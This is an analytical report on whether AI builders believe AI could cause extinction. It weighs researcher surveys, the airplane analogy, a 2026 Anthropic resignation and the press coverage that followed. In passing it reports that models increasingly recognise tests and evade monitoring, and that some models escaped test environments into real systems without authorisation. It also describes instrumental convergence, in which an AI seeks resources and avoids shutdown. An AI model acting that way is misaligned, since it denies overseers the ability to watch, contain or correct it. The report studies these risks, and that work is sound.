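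Calling the slogan false therefore goes too far. It is true of the people who answered the question about control if "extinction" is changed to "extinction or disempowerment". For AI researchers in general, nobody has shown that it is untrue, but it is unsupported, which is a good reason to stop repeating it. The data do support saying that, in a 2022 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 48% of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outdo humans at every task would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. Such a statement should also mention that the median was 5% and that 17% of those invited took part.

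*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, comes close to this. It says "48 percent of respondents", although it puts the total at 738 respondents and calls them attendees of the conferences. No version of the questions supports "everyone dies". Grace concedes that it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents placed on literal extinction, and that some mentioned other outcomes in their written comments.

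### The airplane comparison

The airplane analogy is easier to remember than the survey. In the talk, Harris asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who made it gave it a 10% chance of going down with everybody on board. Raskin put the same question to Holt on NBC, and Holt replied, "Leave me at the gate!" Harari and colleagues opened their essay with the analogy and concluded that technology companies were in a race "to put all of humanity on that plane".

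The comparison works as an argument only if four things hold for AI as they do for the plane:

1. The people in the survey are the engineers of this plane.
2. Their 10% means what an engineer's 10% would mean.
3. The passengers can refuse to board.
4. Nothing at the destination is worth the risk.

The first is the weakest, because most people who answer such surveys don't work at a frontier lab. In the discussion under Grace's 2023 post, one commenter argued that nobody knows which machine-learning work will turn out to be dangerous, and that clever people are good at deciding that theirs won't. The commenter likened them to cold-war scientists who built nuclear missiles and told themselves that at least they weren't building the guidance systems. Someone replied by comparing the researchers to "all of aeronautical engineering and also some physicists studying fluid dynamics", and suggested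 that blaming them all would be like shouting at someone who runs wind-tunnel simulations for cars.

Even if the reply is right, the survey is still relevant to passengers. If half of a large group of aeronautical engineers distrusted another company's plane, most people would want to know why before flying in it. But those engineers would be outside experts giving a warning, whereas the portrayal depends on builders confessing to what they have done.

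Sundin goes further and says that there was no plane, because in 2023 nobody knew how to build superintelligence. Sundin compares asking about its dangers to asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. The respondents also thought it was a long way off, and their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2059. This objection has weakened since then. By September 2026 Axios was reporting "breathtaking leaps" within a year in AI's autonomy and in its ability to speed up AI research. But the objection is still a reason not to treat answers from 2022 as safety assessments of systems that didn't exist yet.

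The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) attacked the second premise the day after the essay appeared. He argued that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and a great deal of data, while estimates of an AI apocalypse are "just made-up numbers". AI Impacts had itself asked respondents for their "current best guesses". *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a forum post, observed that machine-learning researchers' public behaviour seemed "wildly out of step" with the belief that their work had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. One reader replied that a number typed into a survey may not be a person's considered belief. If so, the figure is weaker evidence than it looks that AI builders believe they are risking human extinction.

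But if engineers guessed that a plane had a 10% chance of crashing, it would be sensible to stay on the ground, even if they had no crash statistics because nobody had ever flown such a plane. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment that offers one possible reason to think the AI researchers' guess is far too high. College graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when they were first shown examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace doubts that this explains the survey. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would probably enter 0% or 1% rather than 5%.

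The third premise fails because Holt could stay at the gate, but nobody can individually opt out of a superintelligence that somebody else builds. This strengthens the case against the builders, since the plane comparison understates the complaint about consent. Only governments, or companies acting together, can refuse. Harris agreed with Holt that it wasn't realistic to ask a single company to pause, and pointed to the nuclear test ban treaty as a model. He wants an international agreement, which is much harder to get than walking away from a plane, which is what the audience imagines.

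Someone who skips an ordinary flight loses little, because a later one offers much the same, whereas AI might offer a great deal, and the same respondents thought so. On average they gave a 50% chance to good outcomes, including 24% to extremely good ones, and a 31% chance to bad outcomes, including 14% to extremely bad ones. Sundin joked that one could equally report a "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise", which exaggerates too, because about half of that 50% was for outcomes that were good on balance but not extremely good.

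A patient with a fatal illness may reasonably accept an operation with a 10% risk of death. Harari and colleagues acknowledge that AI could help to defeat cancer, but reply that the height of "the skyscraper of benefits" doesn't matter if the foundation collapses. That reply is too simple, because how much risk is worth taking depends on the possible benefits. They make a better argument elsewhere in the essay, where they ask for more time rather than for anyone to give AI up. If most of the benefits would still be available after a delay, the risk has to be weighed only against what people would lose by waiting, which for those who are seriously ill now could be their lives.

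Defenders of the comparison can concede much of this and still have a strong case, because no regulated industry would accept such a number from its own experts. Harari and colleagues point out that drug companies must put new medicines through rigorous safety checks before selling them, and Axios notes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. This reply depends little on the exact figure. At a 10% risk, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would lose 100 planes daily. If the engineers had overestimated the danger a thousandfold, it would still lose a plane every ten days. Only an error on the scale of the lightning experiment would make its record acceptable, since at a millionth of the stated risk it would lose one plane in about 27 years.

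*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* likewise argues that a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field, so correcting the slogan from 10% to 5% does not rebut this argument.

Axios revived the comparison in September 2026 in a form that avoids several of these problems. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe. The safety head was based on Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who had just given a similar estimate and said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

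This version doesn't rely on the survey. The speaker works for the company building the plane and, by saying "next generation", acknowledges that the dangerous model doesn't exist yet. The passengers could in principle board today's plane and object to the next one, which they couldn't do in the 2023 version. But the estimate comes from one employee, and Boeing's other engineers might disagree with it.

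## The resignation of September 2026

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and that this could happen "by the end of the decade". Until then, critics had based this portrayal mostly on old quotations and survey answers, but Coxon had trained the models himself and stated it outright. Within hours, colleagues still at Anthropic agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, on whom Axios modelled its Boeing safety head, gave his estimate in reply to the resignation.

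### The posts and the replies

*The Wall Street Journal* published the story as an exclusive just before 8 p.m. Eastern time, under a headline that The Daily Wire quotes as "Anthropic Researcher Quits Over 'Out-of-Control' AI Fears". Coxon's posts on X followed 18 minutes later, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026).

Hubinger replied the same night that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and wasn't clearly on track to find one. He also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", the British radio station Gaydio reported. He was worried about AI building smarter versions of itself, which he said "is happening faster than we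 thought".

Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, posted his own thread in a personal capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Marks said that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He added that researchers had no reliable way to align the systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

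Hubinger confirmed Coxon's claim about belief, but not the timeframe. Coxon's "end of the decade" was about four years away, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. If the risk were the same in every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger may well think the risk is higher early or late in that period, but he doesn't say which in his post.

Anthropic didn't contradict its staff. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that its spokesperson pointed to the company's safeguards and said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable way" for companies to pace their releases together. On Wednesday Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI, joined OpenAI's board. According to Axios, he expects that humans would "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence built without more robust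 alignment, and that "most people could die" if that happened.

According to paddo, Dario Amodei told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had written that it might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Amodei wrote in an essay published on 12 September that pacing AI development "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

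### What Coxon did and did not allege

Coxon's posts contain all four of the portrayal's claims, about belief, conduct, motive and consent. He made the claim about consent most vividly when he wrote that the last stage of the race "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", meaning its office chat. His posts are less consistent about belief than his most famous sentence suggests. He also wrote that people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If that is true, many of the AI builders at OpenAI, one of the two companies he accused, don't earnestly believe that AI could kill everyone, or at least haven't thought it through. His description of builders who understand the danger and carry on applies mainly to Anthropic, whose staff, he said, trust nobody else to act responsibly.

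He did not accuse either company of a specific safety breach. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He finally left because of this pressure and because the models, which now often recognise that they are being tested, were becoming harder to monitor. He also did not say that the companies' safety work is fake. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points this out, and summarises his complaint as the work being inadequate for the pressure it operates under.

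Axios misleadingly called Coxon a whistleblower. The journalist Ian Krietzberg objected that Coxon was "not revealing non-public information", and another journalist, Taylor Lorenz, accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Forlini (2026) quotes both in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* and largely agrees with them. Forlini wanted screenshots, emails or examples of executives ignoring a warning, because regulators could have acted on those.

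The criticism is fair about conduct. It matters less for the claim about belief, which Hubinger and Marks supported under their own names. Their statements are better evidence than a leaked email would have been. Coxon's allegation that many executives sound calmer in public than in private is harder to check because he didn't name them. Marks's remark about senior employees is consistent with that allegation, but he didn't name anyone either.

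Others questioned how much Coxon could know. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that he had reached such a definitive conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Coxon told Axios he had been at Anthropic for four months, two months short of when his shares would have vested. That was long enough to learn what his colleagues said they believed, but hardly long enough to learn how the company behaves under pressure. He had spent most of his three years in AI at OpenAI, where he worked on the GPT-4o model, so his account of OpenAI rests on much longer experience than his account of Anthropic.

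### Why this resignation spread

Researchers had left frontier labs with similar warnings before. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's announcement with two of them:

| Resignation | Warning | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "the world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
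| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | The labs are "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million within days |

paddo found that Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, about 28 times as many as Leike's. It had 790,000 likes, or roughly one for every 214 views. The Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) gave the views as "more than 100 million people", although one person can view a post several times. Lichtenberg went further and treated over 100 million accounts as telling the world that extinction was now an acceptable subject, though some of those viewers must have thought Coxon was talking nonsense.

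According to paddo, this resignation differed from earlier ones because serving staff confirmed the concerns. Earlier resignations had met with silence from inside the company, but this time the head of alignment science agreed and gave a number. Paddo reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a "preference cascade", in which people keep a shared opinion to themselves until they see others voice it, and then many quickly speak up. That fits Coxon's allegation about private fear fairly well.

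Confirmation from insiders can't be the whole explanation for the panic. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, some of them senior, had signed an open letter asking for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI development. Coxon received far less support from insiders than that, yet the letter caused no comparable panic. Perhaps the wording mattered, since the letter asked for a policy, while Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans. paddo also counts OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among those who confirmed Coxon's account, but Pachocki had published his call for "extreme caution" two days before Coxon resigned.

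Coxon attributed his reach to timing. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* quotes him on the recent incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that summer that their models had got into real computer systems without authorisation. Forlini thinks these break-ins gave people a concrete example of AI going rogue, which Leike and Sharma had lacked. Lichtenberg puts more weight on the public's existing hostility to data centers.

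A less friendly explanation is that somebody organised the whole thing. The Daily Wire's commentator said "this was an op", though he also thought the concerns deserved serious attention. Sceptics pointed to the exclusive in *The Wall Street Journal* and to three AI-policy accounts that shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo answers that newspapers often agree to hold a story until a set time, and that anyone leaving with a message would arrange this. Advance planning could explain a fast first hour, but it explains much less of the following five days and doesn't explain why Hubinger agreed.

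All of these causes could have worked together. Nobody can test how far the posts would have spread without Hubinger's reply, or without the summer's break-ins.

### The availability cascade

Lichtenberg offers another explanation, which doesn't depend on the quality of the warning. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which a claim seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it.

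The process begins when somebody voices a fear and others pass it on. Those who hear it several times can recall it easily, and people tend to judge easily recalled dangers as likely. Some start to believe the claim and repeat it. Others repeat it because everyone else is talking about it, or keep quiet about their doubts to avoid looking foolish or callous. Each repetition makes the claim easier for the next listeners to recall, so the belief can keep spreading without new evidence.

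Much of that week fits this description. Hubinger replied to Coxon's posts with a percentage that reporters could quote. Politicians and celebrities reacted to the reports, which led to more reports, but very little of this added evidence about whether AI will kill anyone. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. An arts reporter messaged Forlini, who covers AI, to ask for thoughts on "the impending AI apocalypse".

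A related idea, the information cascade, shows how even sensible people can end up copying one another. Suppose Amy, Ben and Clara say in turn whether a warning is true. Each starts undecided and has a private hunch that is right two times out of three. Amy says the warning is true, and Ben, going by his own hunch, says so too. Clara's hunch is that it is false, but she can infer that Amy and Ben both had the opposite hunch, so she reasonably sides with them. Everyone after her is in the same position and does the same. Once a hundred people have agreed, a newcomer who took their answers for separate judgements would be nearly certain that the warning was true, but the answers reflect only the first two hunches, which make it 80% likely.

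In this example the crowd is right four times out of five, so a cascade can spread a true claim as well as a false one. Lichtenberg similarly concludes that Coxon's reach doesn't make his warning more credible than Sharma's or Hinton's. It doesn't make the warning less credible either, so calling the episode a cascade doesn't rebut it.

The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026) compares the episode to a student prank. The software engineer who wrote it once ran into a packed computer lab with some friends and announced that a virus was spreading. Students screamed, pulled out cables and fled, and the pranksters couldn't calm anyone down. The story illustrates how fear spreads, but the pranksters knew there was no virus, whereas Coxon's colleagues appear to mean what they wrote.

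Hubinger, at least, had formed his opinion before this discussion began. Ten months earlier, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he had written as evhub (2025) that most current models are "pretty well aligned" and that he was still very worried about future ones. He adapted that essay from a document for Anthropic staff and thanked both Marks and Benton for discussion or comments. The three had therefore probably influenced one another's views, which is a reason not to count their replies as three separate confirmations.

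### How the press told it

Most outlets relied on the same few posts but interpreted them differently. Axios treated them mainly as a safety alarm. It admitted that the warnings were vague and "impossible to validate", but argued that people who see unreleased models deserve a hearing. It also noted that nobody was describing AI as an imminent threat. The Next Web called the situation "a trap" rather than hypocrisy, because everyone involved seems to think the risk is real and nobody thinks they can stop alone.

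According to Axios, many others saw Hubinger's post as either a "nightmare communications gaffe" or "fear marketing", weeks before a stock-market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. These readings contradict each other, because the first implies that Anthropic would have wanted the post suppressed and the second that Anthropic welcomed it. Both also turn attention from whether Hubinger is right to what his employer gains or loses.

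Many people saw the talk of extinction as marketing. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, promised to look behind "the billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blamed the AI industry for imposing the extinction story on everyone else.

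Gizmodo focused on Coxon himself, calling him a "Doomlord" on a media tour, noting that he had acquired a Wikipedia article within a day, and suggesting that his best-known sentence be read aloud by a campfire with a flashlight under one's chin. Coxon told *Time* that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", because the companies' chief executives had said similar things in public. But he also supplied some of the material for this coverage. He told CBS News that AI development didn't look very different from *The Terminator* (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough ..."*). The celebrity site TMZ titled its interview *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026), which suggests that he had predicted a date.

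The most hostile version came from the computer scientist and author Cal Newport, whose *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* recast Hubinger's reply as a threat from the company. Someone who makes a threat means to cause harm unless others give way, but Hubinger was describing harm that he works to prevent, and he gave the figure as his own.

Several headlines also left out the percentage or the ten-year period in Hubinger's estimate. PinkNews kept both. Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) kept the percentage but changed "more than 10%" to "10%". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* left out the period. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'* left out the percentage, and its quoted phrase combines Coxon's words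 with Hubinger's time frame. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* gave neither figure. KPRC AM 950's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026) left out the percentage and replaced the decade with "Soon".

None of these six headlines mentioned that Hubinger considered the risk from present models low, though Maxwell said so in the first sentence of the article. This is the most serious omission, because someone who reads only the headline could easily conclude that today's chatbots might kill everyone. Leaving out the percentage is less clearly an exaggeration. "AI could kill all humans" would be true even if the chance were one in a million, so the headline is vaguer than Hubinger's post as well as more frightening.

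Press coverage also changed Coxon's own sentence, which was about what AI builders believe. In Forlini's headline, Coxon himself claims that AI could kill everyone by 2030. The subtitle of *Will AI kill us all?* (Doyle, 2026) kept the belief but added that the builders are "racing ahead anyway", which is almost word for word the portrayal this report examines. Huamani's report was more cautious than Coxon and attributed the fear to "some" of those working on AI. "Some" was probably the better word, given what Coxon wrote about OpenAI.

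### The political response

Within about 48 hours of the resignation, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. Lichtenberg takes this as a sign that the Overton window, the range of opinions politicians can safely express, had moved. No earlier resignation had brought such a quick response from both sides. But much of the activity began before the resignation, and paddo points out that Sanders was already drafting the bill. Sanders also arranged a briefing for senators the following week on AI's "extraordinary dangers".

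The resignation coincided with a separate dispute in Britain, where the *Financial Times* had reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked about this at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, agreed that AI "poses risks to our national security" but said it could also help to keep people safer. AJ Bell published the Press Association's report under the headline *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, which combines this answer with Hubinger's estimate. Burnham's quoted answer was about national security, though a hurried reader of the headline might think he had accepted the warning about extinction.

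The former minister Darren Jones responded to the researchers more directly. In a letter to Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, he called for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. He acknowledged that some people saw the warnings as "marketing hype" and concluded, "Either way, governments must now step in." His argument sensibly avoids the dispute about motives, because a company that exaggerates the danger of its products to attract investors also gives governments a reason to inspect them. But the argument doesn't show that a treaty is the right remedy, which depends on how large the danger is.

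The Cabinet Office replied that no country could tackle the risks alone and that the institute would go on testing the most advanced models, but it didn't commit to a treaty. Some members of parliament wanted much more. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, bills introduced by individual members rather than the government very rarely become law.

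## What AI researchers say when they are asked

The Anthropic researchers who confirmed Coxon's account chose to speak about extinction, and people who do that may well be more worried than their colleagues. Several teams have surveyed AI researchers more broadly, including those who would never have raised the subject. In one survey, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. In another, the typical researcher saw a 5% chance of extinction or something similar. These figures can both be right because the surveys asked different questions, but neither is much evidence of what staff at frontier labs believe.

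### The 2023 survey

The 5% comes from the follow-up to the 2022 survey behind the slogan about a 10% chance of extinction. Grace and colleagues ran the follow-up from 5 to 24 October 2023. They tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 in any of six leading AI research venues, reached 18,459 working email addresses, and received 2,778 responses (15%).

Nearly all the respondents estimated the chance of a catastrophe twice, in answer to two questions from the 2022 survey. One was about the long-run effects of machines that outdo people at every task. The other was about human extinction or disempowerment, and they each answered one of three versions of it. A new version covered only the next 100 years.

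| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from failure to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

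Whether AI researchers believe "AI may kill everyone" depends on how high a probability counts as believing it. According to Grace and colleagues, at least 64% gave an extremely bad long-run outcome some chance, 58% gave it at least a 5% chance, 38% at least 10%, and about one in ten at least 25%.

At the same time, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. About a third of all respondents were therefore optimistic but also saw a substantial risk of disaster, so quoting only their hopes or only their fears would misrepresent them.

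### Why the median was 5% and the mean was 16%

Among the 1,321 people who answered the question about future AI advances, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A few high answers can produce a gap like this because they raise the mean without changing the median. Suppose ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. The median would be 5% and the mean would be 16.3%. If the researcher who said 80% had said 20% instead, the mean would fall to 10.3% and the median would still be 5%.

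The real answers were similarly lopsided, with at least a quarter of respondents giving 19% or more. A journalist could accurately report either that the typical AI researcher sees a 5% risk or that AI researchers on average see a 16% risk. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher believes, which is what the portrayal is about. The mean is more useful for combining the researchers' opinions into one estimate of the danger, because it takes into account how high the highest estimates are.

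The means are also inconsistent. Extinction and permanent disempowerment are surely among the extremely bad outcomes, so an extremely bad outcome should be at least as likely as they are, and likelier still when people have been told to assume that the powerful machines exist. Yet its mean was 9.0%, compared with 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances. The layout of the questions probably explains some of the difference. People who have to divide 100% among five outcomes are reminded to leave room for the good ones, unlike people who fill in a single blank. It's hard to say which layout measures opinion more accurately, but beliefs can't be very firm if the estimate nearly doubles when the layout changes.

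### The London survey

The 3% comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London that avoided probabilities. The team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a large online archive since 2020, and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses from people who worked in more than 90 countries, 77% of them at universities or research organisations.

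The London team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the responses it analysed amount to 4.3% of the people it invited. Grace contrasts this with the 15% who took part in the 2023 survey, and also objects that the team left out a fifth of the completed surveys. The team says in its paper that it used only completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent box, which is a good reason to exclude the others. The low response rate is a bigger weakness. The team offered no payment, so people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer, though those feelings could have been enthusiasm or disgust as easily as fear.

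O'Donovan and colleagues report that 87% of the London respondents thought the benefits of AI outweigh or match the risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. In a separate survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. Tech Brew (2025) splits the 87% into the 54% of researchers who saw more benefits than risks and the 33% who saw a rough balance. This second group aren't obviously optimists, since they think the risks are about as large as the benefits.

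The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. They sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, putting some answers into two or three. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). About 3% named existential risk, fewer than the 5.1% who named hype.

The 3% is slightly too low as a measure of concern about losing control, because the researchers put another 4.0% of answers in a separate category for alignment and control. Some of those people may have been thinking of a superintelligence that escapes its makers, and others of a bank's lending software. Even if they all meant superintelligence, the total would be about 7%.

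### Why 3% and 5% do not conflict

Asking people for their greatest worry makes them rank their worries, while asking for a probability makes them consider one danger by itself. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually wipe out humanity, and is almost certain that it is already filling her country's elections with fake videos. She would answer 5% if asked for the probability of extinction, but fake videos if asked what worries her most. In a survey of 4,000 researchers with her views, the median probability would be 5% and nobody would name existential risk as their greatest worry.

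The London survey's result would also be 3% if 3% of researchers were terrified of extinction and the other 97% thought it impossible. So the result doesn't show how many researchers believe AI may kill everyone.

Some reports of the survey treat researchers' greatest worry as their only one. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) does this in its headline. The team's own account, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, makes much the same mistake when it answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". The survey suggests that few researchers are *mainly* concerned about the existential threat, but those with a different main concern may still worry about it.

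The top concerns in the 2023 survey matched those in the London one. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 people how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. For manipulation of public opinion the figure was 79%, and for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses it was 73%.

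A sceptic could object that a 5% chance of eight billion people dying amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and that it seems odd for anyone who believes that to worry more about fake videos. Elena may reasonably think that extinction is many decades away, or that she can do something about fake videos and nothing about superintelligence. She may also find it hard to feel anything about so abstract a danger. But it is also possible that she doesn't quite believe her own number. The London result is weak evidence that many researchers aren't firmly committed to the 5% figure, and fairly strong evidence against the idea that the profession works in dread of killing everyone.

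### Objections to asking for a probability

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction, and that some made respondents assume machines will one day outdo humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts.

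The assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the results, though the complaint about it is reasonable. It applied only to the question about long-run outcomes. If it had pushed people towards alarming answers, that question should have produced the highest figures, but it produced the lowest, with 38% of respondents giving at least a 10% chance, compared with 41% to 51% on the three questions about extinction or disempowerment.

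Dietterich's refusal raises a different problem. If researchers who think the danger is overblown tend to decline, the respondents will look more worried than the field is. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll which suggested that roughly 10% of the people who didn't respond might have stayed away because of their opinions, and thinks even that is too high. Of the 18,459 people the team reached, 15,681 didn't respond, so 10% would be about 1,570 people, or 8.5% of everyone reached. If all of them would have answered 0%, and the respondents represent everybody else, the share who see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome falls from 58% to 53%, and the median answer stays at 5%.

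Other differences in who responded partly cancel out. Women were about a third less likely than average to take part, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also took part less often, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10%, twice that of Europeans and North Americans.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained to Scientific American that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. He has a point, since one respondent might have pictured terrorists with an engineered virus and another a machine that seizes power, though both were answering the same question. But a more specific question wouldn't necessarily have produced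 lower estimates. Of the four wordings, the only one that named a cause, humans' inability to control AI, had the highest median.

The London team, O'Donovan and colleagues, argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. The objection about variety applies to anyone who quotes only the median, but much less to Grace and colleagues, who published the spread of answers. They wrote that such wide disagreement was a reason to doubt the forecasts, since most of them must be wrong.

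Grace defends the questions on two grounds. First, even very rough guesses from thousands of researchers are enough to show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction. People used to say that none did, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. Second, governments have to decide what to do about AI whether or not anybody can forecast it well, and their decisions already rest on guesses that nobody has written down.

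The first of these replies is the stronger one and matters most here. AI researchers may be hopeless at predicting extinction. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* reports that the median estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million in the experiment that used lightning as an example of a rare event. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how dangerous AI is. But the portrayal is about what builders believe, and a person can sincerely believe a bad forecast. The only problem for testing it is that respondents may not believe the numbers they give, and neither the critics nor Grace can entirely settle that with another questionnaire.

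### Why researchers disagree

Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, was far smaller, with 111 AI experts, but it was designed to find the reasons behind their opinions. Field found that the experts fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may fail to control. 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. This idea is one of the main steps in the argument that AI might kill everyone. The least worried experts also tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

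Intelligibberish concludes from these figures that most researchers are calm because they haven't studied the question. That may be true of some. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% to human extinction or disempowerment, against 5% for those who had thought about them little. But both results could also arise because worried people read more about the risks. Someone who dismissed the argument quickly wouldn't learn its vocabulary, but might still be right.

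Answers to the 2023 survey suggest where the disagreement lies. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, such as talking like a human expert on most topics. The median respondent gave ten of them at least an even chance. The exception was "take actions to attain power", the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. Most respondents also agreed that making AI do what people want, rather than exactly what they ask for, is an important problem, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they generally didn't think it more valuable to work on now than those other problems. A typical respondent therefore seems to have thought that the problem was real and difficult, but that there was still time to work on it.

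By 2025 some leading researchers were less sure about the timing. In interviews with 25 of them, from frontier labs and universities, 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. They feared recursive self-improvement. The 2023 respondents had been divided on how fast that could go. The median respondent put the chance that the argument for a sudden, self-feeding acceleration is broadly correct at about even, as in 2016 and 2022.

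The 25 interviews are useful for showing how well-informed people reason, but much less useful for counting opinions. The interviewers picked prominent people, so 20 out of 25 is not a measure of opinion across the field. A person can also call a risk severe and urgent without expecting it to kill everyone.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts judged that a deadly AI catastrophe is about five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. If progress is rapid, they expected AI to account for roughly two-thirds of this century's global catastrophic risk. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt.

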